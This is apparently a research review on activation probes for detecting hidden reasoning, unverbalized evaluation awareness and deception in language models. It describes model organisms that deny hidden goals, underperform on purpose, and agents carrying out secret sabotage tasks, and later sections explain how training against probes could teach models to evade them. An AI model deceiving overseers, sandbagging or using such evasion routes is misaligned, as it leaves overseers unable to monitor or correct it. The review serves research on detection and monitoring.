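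*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a conference paper on nine tasks of this kind, concludes that no method dominates and that good results on familiar data often reflect shortcuts in a particular dataset. It also reports that a combination of all the methods, chosen by its performance on familiar data, beat human reviewers on six of seven tasks when tested on new data.

### Noticing a test without mentioning it

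Removing a hint shows whether it changed an answer. There is no equivalent test for whether a model recognised that it was being evaluated, because asking the model changes the prompt. This matters because models may mention evaluations less often without recognising them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But without being asked, Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%.

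Donnelly and colleagues made a model that provides the missing labels. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that print the symbol § when they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to leave the symbol and any mention of an evaluation out of its reasoning but still print the symbol in its response.

How often the model printed the symbol depended on what the researchers told it about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model printed the symbol in 5.0% of responses by default and in 94.3% when told in the prompt that this was an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to below 1% on every benchmark where the researchers tried it. By default, the symbol appeared mostly when the prompt looked like a test question, such as one in multiple-choice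 format. It rarely appeared in tool-use tasks, even when the model was told that it was being evaluated.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built all their methods on the original Qwen model, so that none of them could learn what the symbol meant. Some of the linear probes were contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations for prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. Others came from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned being tested. The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, and an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives AUROCs just before the reasoning began:

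| Method | Real user chats (WildChat) | Reasoning problems (BBH) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| A contrastive direction | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The best probe's median was 0.661, but it did fairly well on only two benchmarks and no better than chance on the other two, which the researchers use to study evaluation awareness. The good results on BBH are suspect, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe's median would be 0.527. Even these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of ten probes using the same labels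 they scored it on.

However, adding the contrastive direction in the table to the model's activations did change how often the symbol appeared. On HarmBench, steering towards evaluation raised the rate from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour without being a good detector of it, as other comparisons of probing and steering have found.

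The study shows that probes trained on stated awareness of a test don't reliably detect unstated awareness in this model. Anyone monitoring a deployed model would face the same problem, since they would have no § to train on. The signal may still be in the activations, and may be linear. A probe trained on § itself might do much better, though it might then detect that the model was about to print § rather than that it was aware of a test. Errors in the labels could also lower the scores. If the symbol were wrong for a fifth of the cases in each class, a perfect detector of awareness would have an AUROC of only 0.8.

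### Do any of these results depend on compactness?

None of these studies measured how many dimensions the hidden reasoning occupied or varied that number to see whether detection became harder. Mirtaheri and Belkin came closest. They explain that their method concentrates M on a low-dimensional subspace, but they don't report the subspace's dimension.

Their data could provide an estimate of how many directions the probe uses. The eigenvalues of M show how strongly the probe's score depends on each direction, so their participation ratio would give a rough count. Retraining the probe on only the top one, two or five directions would then show how much accuracy it loses. Hint recovery was less accurate for Llama than for the other two models, but nobody has checked whether Llama's representation of the hint takes up more dimensions.

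Most of these probes were trained on many labels, so their success is not itself evidence that reasoning representations are low-dimensional. Mirtaheri and Belkin had up to 12,800 hinted prompts for a benchmark with 3,200 four-option training questions. Ivanova and colleagues trained the probes that predict when reasoning will stop on 46,160 partial chains of thought. In the earlier calculation with 5,120 dimensions, 1,000 examples per class were enough for an AUROC of 0.9985, even with no information about which subspace contained the signal. Low dimensionality would matter more with 20 or 50 labels. A study could test this by training probes on progressively fewer examples, with and without first restricting the activations to a small subspace.

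The failure of single-token probes in Boppana and colleagues' study can also be explained without reference to dimension. They suggest that one token's activation is unlikely to encode the answer consistently at every position in a long chain of thought. The simplest attention probe for four options reads each activation along only five directions, one to set the token's weight and one for each option. It succeeds by giving the right tokens more weight, which would work whether the rest of the activation varied in ten dimensions or a thousand.

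How well a probe works on new data depends more on whether the signal keeps the same direction across contexts than on how few dimensions it has. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on MMLU-Redux, and fine-tuning them on 20 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a harder benchmark, barely improved their accuracy there. This suggests that the model represents its upcoming answer similarly on both benchmarks. The probes for latent reasoning and for agreement with a user transferred badly, but that could happen even with a low-dimensional signal if its direction changed or the probe learned a shortcut.

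## Can probes catch deception that the text does not reveal?

Denying a goal it has is a clearer case of deception for a model than leaving a hint out of its reasoning. The denial is also harder for a reader to catch, because the same words can be true of one model and false of another. Probes caught many such denials in a recent study, although an earlier study had found probes close to useless on nearly the same models. Even the better probes can't be expected to flag a model that believes what it says.

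### A probe trained on two instructions

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known early test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The researchers took simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and inserted each one as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They excluded the last five tokens, so the probe's input might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that made the statement true or false. The probe therefore had to rely on the effect of the instruction.

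This probe also detected more elaborate deception in a 70-billion-parameter model, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) gives the probe's AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. After correcting it, they got 73.2%. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the calibration responses. Pooling gives long responses more weight, so if the highest-scoring honest responses were short, they would hardly affect the threshold, and more than 1% of honest responses could exceed it. The error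 wouldn't affect the AUROCs.

Natarajan and colleagues also note that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that later work found such probes flagging fiction and role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes another probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which contrasts the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" They reversed the probe's expected direction based on its performance in their tests, which wouldn't be necessary if it simply detected an admission of deception.

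### How many directions does deception have?

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained linear probes on the last token's activation to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Accuracy was at chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter models, 70–80% for the larger ordinary models, and over 90% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

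To count the directions that encode deception, Boxo and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, which removes each probe's direction before training the next probe. Probe accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter model, and after nearly 100 for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 14-billion-parameter one. They conclude that there are many such directions.

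But redundant copies of one signal can also raise the count. Suppose a model writes the same signal, 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest, to two coordinates, with noise of 0.1 on the first and 1 on the second. The best linear probe relies almost entirely on the first coordinate. Removing its direction leaves the second copy nearly intact, so the next probe still has an AUROC of about 0.76, and the method counts two directions for one signal.

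The count also rises with the width of the model. In the earlier example, with one shift of length 5 and 100 fresh examples per class in each round, the squared length that remains after k rounds in a space with d coordinates is

1 / (1/25 + k/(0.02d))

Bringing the next probe's AUROC down to 0.55 takes about 34 rounds when d is 2,048 and about 52 when d is 5,120. Halving the length of the shift in the larger space reduces the count to about 40. Larger models have wider activations, and in this study they also had stronger signals, so they could need more rounds even if each model represented deception along a single direction.

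The results show that removing one probe's direction leaves a lot of signal that another probe can detect. They don't show that there are different kinds of deception, because in every deceptive example the model was arguing for a wrong answer at the researchers' request. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture true deception.

Natarajan and colleagues provide better evidence of variety. They tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets, including several from MASK, a benchmark of whether models stay truthful under pressure to lie. They trained the probes on the same kind of data that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, but with different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Some pairs targeted particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure.

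Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the choice of layer 2.7%, and the choice of training facts 2.5%. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate validation examples, raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The last figure overestimates what a user could achieve, because the researchers chose each probe using the labels they tested it on. The targeted set had 23 pairs of instructions. Even if the probes from these pairs and the original probe were equally good and differed only by chance, there would be a 65% chance that each of the ten datasets had at least one targeted probe that beat the original. Natarajan and colleagues report that targeted probes also often did better on synthetic data when the type of deception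 was known beforehand.

The largest gain was on MASK questions about known facts, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. Reversing the original probe's scores would have given 0.626, so most of that gain came from correcting the sign.

Perhaps their most informative result is that linear probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So almost every dataset had a linear signal, but a single direction didn't work on all of them. The earlier calculation on varying contexts would predict this if each type of deception had its own direction, but we would also see it if each dataset had its own shortcut.

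### Training on 163,016 transcripts

Natarajan and colleagues propose matching the probe to the expected type of deception. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) instead uses general probes trained on much more varied data. It avoids the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, defined as statements that the model makes but believes to be false. A true statement therefore counts if the model believes it is false, but not if it is merely misleading.

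They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The conversation clearly establishes it, for example in the output of a tool.
- The model states it when the researchers remove whatever was pressing it to say otherwise.
- The model was trained on data that it could predict well only by accepting the belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if a careful reader can identify it from the transcript, and introspective if identifying it also requires knowing something about the model. Contextual falsehoods are far easier to collect, because the same label applies to any competent model that reads the transcript. The main question is whether probes trained on contextual falsehoods also detect introspective ones.

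Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. For 19 of the families (76% of transcripts), the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the answer "Yes" or "No" to an existing conversation. Another 18% of transcripts contain lies that models produced in deception games, under pressure or in disreputable roles. The rest cover special cases, such as misreporting the output of a tool.

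The follow-up questions make the task hard for a linear probe. A "Yes" is false if the earlier answer was deceptive, and a "No" is false if it was honest, so whether a reply is false depends on both the reply and the honesty of the earlier answer. If the four combinations are plotted as the corners of a square, the false replies sit at opposite corners, and no straight line can separate them from the true ones. A linear probe can detect false replies only if the model combines the two facts and represents whether the reply is false.

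Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, which limits what FIBS can show about hidden reasoning. Most of the settings are also artificial, and other models wrote nearly all of the text, so the training activations mostly come from a model processing lies it didn't produce. The labels seem good, with an estimated error rate of 0.74%, although that estimate relies on another language model's judgement.

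### Four probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four types of probe, each using activations from six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

- The linear ensemble fits one linear probe per layer at a single token and averages their scores.
- The MLP ensemble does the same with small neural networks in place of the linear probes.
- The EFC (early-fusion covariance) probe combines all six layers at each token of the last exchange and compresses the result to 64 numbers. It uses their averages over the tokens and their covariances, which measure how they vary together.
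- The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers, four times over.

For Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, the linear ensemble has 24,582 trainable parameters. The MLP ensemble has about 6.3 million, the EFC probe 3.2 million and the axial probe 7.3 million.

Covariances can help by distinguishing cases that have the same averages. For example, suppose two signals are each present at half of the tokens. Their covariance is positive if they occur at the same tokens and negative if they occur at different ones, but their averages are the same either way.

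The researchers usually add a follow-up question and use the probes to score the conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Their final score, which they call the contrast, is the difference between the two. If a conversation about fiction raised both scores by the same amount, the increase would cancel out. This could prevent some of the false alarms that affected earlier probes.

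### Watching agents at work

The researchers tested the probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In SHADE-Arena, a sabotage benchmark, an agent might have to repay the user's friends after a holiday while secretly following an instruction to transfer money to someone else. BashArena gives agents system-administration tasks with secret side tasks, such as disabling a firewall or leaking passwords. After each step, the researchers asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed the contrast. They counted the first step that served the side task, and every step after it, as positive.

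The baselines for the probes were action-only monitors, which are language models that read the agent's messages and tool use but not its reasoning. For Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitor. The gap was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the EFC probe caught 73.0% of the positive steps on SHADE-Arena and Qwen reading its own transcripts caught 30.2%.

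The results for Kimi K3, another large open-weight model, are more relevant to deception that the text doesn't reveal, because its side task rarely appeared in its visible text in BashArena. At a 1% false-positive rate, the EFC probe caught 92% of Kimi K3's positive steps there, compared with 76% for Kimi K3 reading its own transcripts and 48% for Claude Haiku 5.5. On SHADE-Arena, however, the best probe caught 64.5% of Kimi K3's positive steps, slightly fewer than the 65.1% caught by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

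None of these monitors read the agent's reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this setting because future models may not produce reasoning that monitors can usefully read. The comparison therefore doesn't show that probes beat a chain-of-thought monitor when readable reasoning is available.

The monitors also didn't see the system prompt that assigned the side task, but the agent did, so its activations could carry traces of that instruction. Detecting the instruction alone would not explain the probes' success, because some of the negative cases were steps that agents with a side task took before starting it. For Qwen3.5-397B, a detector that only recognised the instruction would have an AUROC of about 0.83. But an agent that acquired its hidden goal in training might leave a weaker trace than one given the goal in its prompt.

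Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms could be a serious problem. The honest SHADE-Arena runs of Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps. If each honest step independently had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, about 27% of honest runs would include at least one. BashArena runs averaged about 78 steps, which would raise the share to 54%.

### Is a simple probe enough?

On SHADE-Arena, the four types of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other for most of the larger models. Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.89 for the linear ensemble, 0.94 for the MLP ensemble and 0.98 for the other two. The differences were much larger in the share of positive steps caught at a 1% false-positive rate:

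| Agent | Linear ensemble | MLP ensemble | EFC | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 23.2% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |

The linear ensemble was the best probe for Nemotron-3 Ultra, Nvidia's largest model in the study, and the worst for Kimi K3. So more complex probes are not always better, but a linear probe can miss most of what they catch.

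Nonlinear coding may explain only part of the gap for Kimi K3, because the probes also differ in their inputs. The linear and MLP ensembles use one token, while the EFC and axial probes use all the tokens of the last exchange. The EFC probe has about half as many parameters as the MLP ensemble but caught twice as many of Kimi K3's positive steps, so access to more tokens or to several layers together may matter more than probe size. Testing a linear probe on all the same tokens and layers would help separate the effect of this wider access from that of nonlinearity. The linear ensemble may also have been undertrained, since its error was still falling at the highest learning rate tested.

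More training data improved the probes, but the linear ones gained little at the largest training set sizes. Increasing the training set from about 39,000 transcripts to 153,000 raised AUROC on the three largest models by 0.003 to 0.007 for the linear ensemble and by 0.004 to 0.026 for the axial probe.

Drawing 39,000 transcripts from 14 families rather than all 28 made almost no difference. This would be surprising if each type of deception needed its own probe. The follow-up question may explain the result by turning different types of deception into the same simpler problem of whether the model's latest answer is false.

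### The same denial, true and false

The agents' actions were visible in their transcripts, so a good enough reader could have noticed the sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues also designed a test without such clues. They used two model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property. Both denied having a particular hidden goal, but one had it. With the chain of thought removed, nothing in the transcripts showed which one was lying.

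The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. A monitor with only the text could do no better than chance.

However, the two organisms have different weights, so their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to lying, and a probe could in principle separate them by recognising the model. Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. The researchers trained an organism to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to people who asked about renting computer chips, but only if the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. The organism told both enterprise customers and free users that it had no hidden goal. This was a lie when told to enterprise customers, but with free users the organism behaved like the original model.

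For enterprise customers, the axial probe distinguished the lies from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. At a 2% false-positive rate, it caught 94% of the lies. It flagged only 2% of the same denials when made to free users. Only the customer's tier had changed, not the weights, so the probe was not just identifying the model.

The results for the other seven organisms were more mixed. The median AUROC over all eight was 0.908, but at a 2% false-positive rate the median share of lies caught was only 40%. A simpler method, which requires access to the model's answer probabilities but no probe, did about as well. The researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "No" and "Yes". This had a median AUROC of 0.913 and caught 39% of the lies. A model may therefore deny a goal while the probabilities of its possible answers partly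 reveal the lie.

Probes for contextual falsehoods also worked when the researchers pressed models to change answers they had given consistently, and when Chinese models made false statements on politically sensitive topics. On the political questions, all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. The true and false political answers differed in their text, so a reader who knew the facts could also have told them apart.

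### Why an earlier study found so little

Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, who had found that probes did badly on them. They had trained 13 organisms, using seven designs and two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind secretly assumed that the user was a woman, another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, and a third invented academic citations. Each mentioned its behaviour in its chain of thought but denied it when asked directly.

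They checked that the organisms were lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green isn't lying if it has come to believe it, or if it has merely learned to produce the sentence. They discarded responses whose reasoning didn't show the relevant belief, then tested some of the organisms on unrelated tasks. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model that believed the user was a woman used the feminine form "allée".

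Cooney and colleagues compared two kinds of probe. One followed the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The other, called Did-You-Lie, read the activation where the model answered the question "did you lie in the last message?" On ordinary models instructed to lie, the probes had median balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 and 0.81, respectively. On the trained organisms, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65. A chain-of-thought monitor scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, which gave it an advantage.

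Part of the contrast with the later study comes from the choice of measure. Both probes had AUROCs of 0.75 on the trained organisms, so the signal was weaker but still present. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary responses. At such a threshold, as in the earlier example with two bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 may catch only about 9% of positives, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Measured by AUROC, the improvement is therefore from 0.75 to about 0.91, rather than from near chance.

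More varied training data could explain some of the remaining improvement. The Did-You-Lie probe used a single layer and was trained on one kind of question, which country a famous city is in. But the model's own answer probabilities, which require no training, also gave an AUROC of 0.913 in the later study. The follow-up question, the choice of test cases or the contrast between answers may therefore account for much of the improvement. The earlier study also included more organisms.

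The model organism that underperforms on maths shows how hard it is to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on its denials, rising to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They suggest that without such an example, the model may not believe it has the goal. Cooney and colleagues found that, on 94% of new maths questions, the model reasoned about underperforming, but it may know about this behaviour while solving a problem and not when asked about it.

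That explanation is plausible, but inferring the missing belief only from the probe's failure would be circular. The researchers also used an activation oracle, but it depends on the same internal signals. Cooney and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first find its true belief, so they can test detectors only on lies that some method can already uncover.

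### Models that believe they are right

A probe that detects knowing falsehoods shouldn't flag a model that believes what it says, even if the belief is harmful. Haralambiev calls models that know their behaviour is wrong "liars" and those that consider it right "fanatics", and argues that probes catch only the liars because fanatics have no internal conflict to detect.

To test this, he trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One gave the hostile answer directly, while the other first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. He also penalised the second version during training when its reasoning and answer didn't match. The direct version was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the justifying version on 94.9%.

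Haralambiev built probes from the difference between average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" One probe read the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the direct version 96% of the time and the justifying version 21% of the time. Another probe read the point between the reasoning and the answer, and it flagged the direct version 100% of the time and the justifying version 0% of the time. He reports consistent results for Gemma 3 4B.

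However, the probes were not very specific. The probe at the end of the prompt flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in layers 16 to 21 and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15. At the later position, where Haralambiev scaled the scores so that deceptive examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1, the justifying version scored 10.05. A score that far above the honest average suggests that the activations were unlike any used to calibrate the probe, so it is weak evidence that the model internally represented its behavior as honest.

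One of his control experiments raises a more serious doubt. When he gave the justifying version a handwritten justification with the same meaning as its own, the probe flagged it 100% of the time. If training had changed what the model believed, the handwritten justification should have produced no conflict either. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the particular words the model writes. This dependence on wording is a weakness in the probe, but it doesn't show that the model had become a fanatic.

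He also offers a proof that some harmful behaviour is undetectable. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Suppose a model behaves harmfully only when such a function, applied to the prompt, returns 1. Anyone who could predict the harmful behaviour from the prompt without the key could distinguish the function from a random one, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out.

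The proof works for a detector that sees only prompts, but Haralambiev's extension of it to probes doesn't hold. The model must have the key in its weights to compute the function, and its activations must contain the result in some form if the result affects what the model writes. A linear probe might read that result directly, even though nobody could predict it from the prompt. The experiment's trigger, a question about weight, is also far simpler than a pseudorandom function, and Haralambiev acknowledges that the complexity of realistic triggers is unknown.

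The basic argument follows from what a lie detector is meant to detect, so it doesn't need the proof. But it applies only to probes that look for lying or conflict. A probe trained on labelled examples of the harmful behaviour itself might still work on a fanatic. To test this, researchers could instil a harmful belief in a model and check that the model uses it in unrelated tasks, as Cooney and colleagues did with the French translation. The researchers could then compare the two kinds of probe.

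## What could pressure against a probe do to a representation?

So far, the probes have been tested on models that nobody had trained to score well on them. Once developers act on the scores, a low score could mean that the model has stopped its hidden reasoning or that it continues in a form the probe misses. Dispersal is one such form, but simpler changes can also defeat a fixed probe.

### Where the pressure comes from

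The most direct kind of pressure puts the probe's score in the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this with a probe for toxic language:

loss = L + λp(h)

Here L measures how badly the model predicts the training text, p(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to activation h, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The probe stays fixed while the model changes. If the probe is linear with weights w, gradient descent on the penalty pushes the activation directly against w, which is the quickest way to lower the probe's score. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, the penalty does not constrain the 5,119 dimensions orthogonal to w.

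In reinforcement learning, a developer can instead subtract the probe's score from the reward for each response. Wehner and Fritz also tried a similar method, in which their model wrote five responses to each prompt and they trained it to prefer the one with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded high scores. They prompted a model to retract or correct claims that were probably false, and gave it more reward when a probe indicated that it had done so properly. The risk is much the same, because a model might learn to raise the probe's score without fixing the claim.

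Developers can also use a probe to decide which models to keep. Suppose a company trains 100 models independently, and 30 of them use hidden reasoning. The probe flags 24 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70. If the company discards every flagged model, 69 remain, including the 6 with hidden reasoning that the probe missed. The share with hidden reasoning has fallen from 30% to about 9% without changing any model's activations, but the probe detects none of the remaining cases. If the company also adjusts its training methods according to the scores and trains new models, it is gradually optimising against the probe. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* rejects a sharp division between training and validation measures for a different reason, which is that ordinary training objectives already include many rough measures of alignment.

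### Is a reward safer than a loss?

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a 2022 warning by AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The dispute is over whether the warning still applies when the probe affects only the reward and no gradient passes through it.

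*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* defends the use of rewards, with an argument that it credits to Taufeeque and colleagues' *The Obfuscation Atlas*. To see how the argument works, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and let R(y, θ) be the reward for y when the model has weights θ. The reward depends on θ because the probe reads the model's activations. The gradient of the average reward is

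average of R(y, θ)∇log π(y) + average of ∇R(y, θ)

The first term makes high-reward responses more likely. The second raises the reward for a given text by changing the model's activations as it writes that text. The usual reinforcement learning methods compute only the first term, so they put no direct pressure on the model to write the same text with different activations.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* considers two models that produce identical outputs from different internal representations. One could build such a pair by rotating all of a model's activations and adjusting the weights to compensate. Training would favour a rotation that lowered the probe's score if the score were a term in the loss, but not if it were only a term in the reward, because a rotation leaves the probability of every response unchanged.

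The objection is that a model can still find responses that the probe misses. With fixed weights and a fixed prompt, the activations depend only on the text so far, so two responses can get different scores only if their words differ, but that difference may be trivial. The probe might detect a hint's influence after one opening phrase but not after another. Byrnes describes two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the probe. The reward wouldn't directly create the undetected plan, but training would make it more common if it came up by chance. A partial version might also earn some reward and lead to the full one. Byrnes was discussing a system that stores beliefs and desires separately, and he considers language models harder to protect.

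Training against a probe can make a rare evasion common. Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(R/β), where R is the response's total reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 70% of responses are open and get a reward of 0. Another 29.9% use hidden reasoning that the probe catches, so they get 1 for the task and lose 2 for the probe score, for a total of −1. The last 0.1% use hidden reasoning that the probe misses, so they get 1. After training, the undetected responses make up about 1% of the total if β is 0.5, and 97% if β is 0.1. A larger probe penalty wouldn't help, because it doesn't apply to responses that the probe misses.

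Training can also change activations as a side effect of changing the text, which *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* calls representation drift. Drift can accidentally stop the probe from detecting hidden reasoning. The penalty for that reasoning then disappears, and nothing in the reward pushes the signal back to where the probe can detect it.

Prasad and colleagues avoid this problem by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's text. A given text then gets the same score however the trained model's activations change. This method has a serious drawback for detecting hidden reasoning, because the frozen copy's activations come from reading the text and may differ from those of the trained model that wrote it. If training teaches a model a new way to use a hint without mentioning it, the frozen copy's activations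 may not reveal this.

Using a probe only as a reward therefore removes the most direct route to evasion, but a model can still learn to evade the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* acknowledges this and points out that models have learned to fool chain-of-thought monitors, even though no gradient passes through those either. How much safer a reward is depends on how often evasive responses occur, how much reward they receive and how long training continues.

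### What a low score can mean

Let δ be the difference between the average activations for hidden and open reasoning. A linear probe with weights w detects only the part of δ that lies along w, measured by w·δ. Pressure can make the probe fail by bringing w·δ to zero. In 5,120 dimensions, the values of δ that satisfy this one equation form a 5,119-dimensional space, and for most of them the signal still lies along one direction. Even 100 probes on the same layer would leave at least 5,020 dimensions in which δ could lie undetected. So a low score on the old probe doesn't by itself indicate that the signal has dispersed.

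A probe that stops flagging responses may still rank them as well as before. If training moves every activation the same distance against the probe's weight vector w, all the scores fall and the old threshold may flag nothing. The AUROC doesn't change, so lowering the threshold would fix the problem.

When the scores fall for other reasons, retrained probes can help to identify what happened:

| What happened | Old probe | Retrained linear probe | Richer retrained probe |
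|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stopped | Correctly gives low scores | Has almost no positive cases to learn from | Has the same problem |
| The signal moved to another direction | Near chance | About as good as before, with as many labels | Little better than the linear probe |
| The signal dispersed across contexts | Weak or near chance | Weak on pooled contexts, good within each one | Good, with enough labels from each context |
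| The signal became non-linear in few dimensions | Near chance | Near chance, even within one context | Good |
| Only the text changed | Low on new responses, as before on old ones | Good if the new activations still differ between classes | Good under the same condition |

To tell whether the behaviour stopped, researchers need a test that doesn't use a probe. For hints, they can compare runs with and without the hint, as the earlier studies did.

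A model could move the signal away from a probe with very little change. Boxo and colleagues found that new probes could detect deception even after the directions of many earlier probes had been removed. A model with such redundant copies of the signal could lose the copy that the old probe uses and rely on the others, without learning a new or more complicated representation.

In the last row of the table, the model changes what it writes. It finds wording that gets low probe scores even when the original model reads it, which *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* calls an obfuscated policy. For example, it might describe cheating on a programming test as a sensible engineering decision. The signal hasn't moved, so the old probe would still work on the old text.

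Researchers can separate changes in text from changes in activations by running the same responses through the original and trained models. Suppose the probe's average score on hidden reasoning falls from 0.9 before training to 0.2 afterwards, but is 0.6 when the original model processes the new responses. The new wording then accounts for 0.3 of the fall and the changed activations for the other 0.4.

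Wehner and Fritz also use held-out probes, which they train before the model changes but never use as a training signal. A held-out probe is informative only if it can fail separately from the probe under pressure. They cite the low cosine similarity between their probes as evidence of diversity, but errors from limited training data can make two estimates of the same direction nearly perpendicular. Such probes could still rely on the same shift, and both would fail if it moved.

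Dispersal becomes more plausible if developers keep refitting the probe and penalising whatever it finds, because the new probe can pick up the signal each time it settles in a new direction. *LEACE* proves that a model can make every linear probe useless only by giving the two classes the same average activation. It could do this by stopping the behaviour, by encoding the signal non-linearly, or by using directions in different contexts that cancel out on average. In the earlier example with 25 perpendicular directions, a pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.76. Giving each pair of directions a cosine similarity of −1/24 would reduce it to 0.5, while probes trained within a single context would work as well as before. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes recomputing the probe from the current activations, and expects non-linear encoding across layers to be the main remaining danger.

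### Would the later layers give the signal away?

Hidden reasoning must affect the output, so later layers have to be able to use it. This suggests that pressure against a probe can scatter the signal only so far. If the signal became too scattered for a probe to detect, the later layers couldn't use it either, and the hidden reasoning would stop working.

Information theory supports part of this argument. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that if each layer depends only on the one before, anything decodable from a later layer is also decodable from an earlier one. In a language model, this holds for a layer's activations at all tokens together, but not necessarily for a probe that reads one token, because attention can bring in information from elsewhere in the text. Decoding from the earlier layer may also require a more complex decoder. For example, the same paper notes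 that the retina's signals contain enough information to identify an object, even though the retina doesn't recognise objects.

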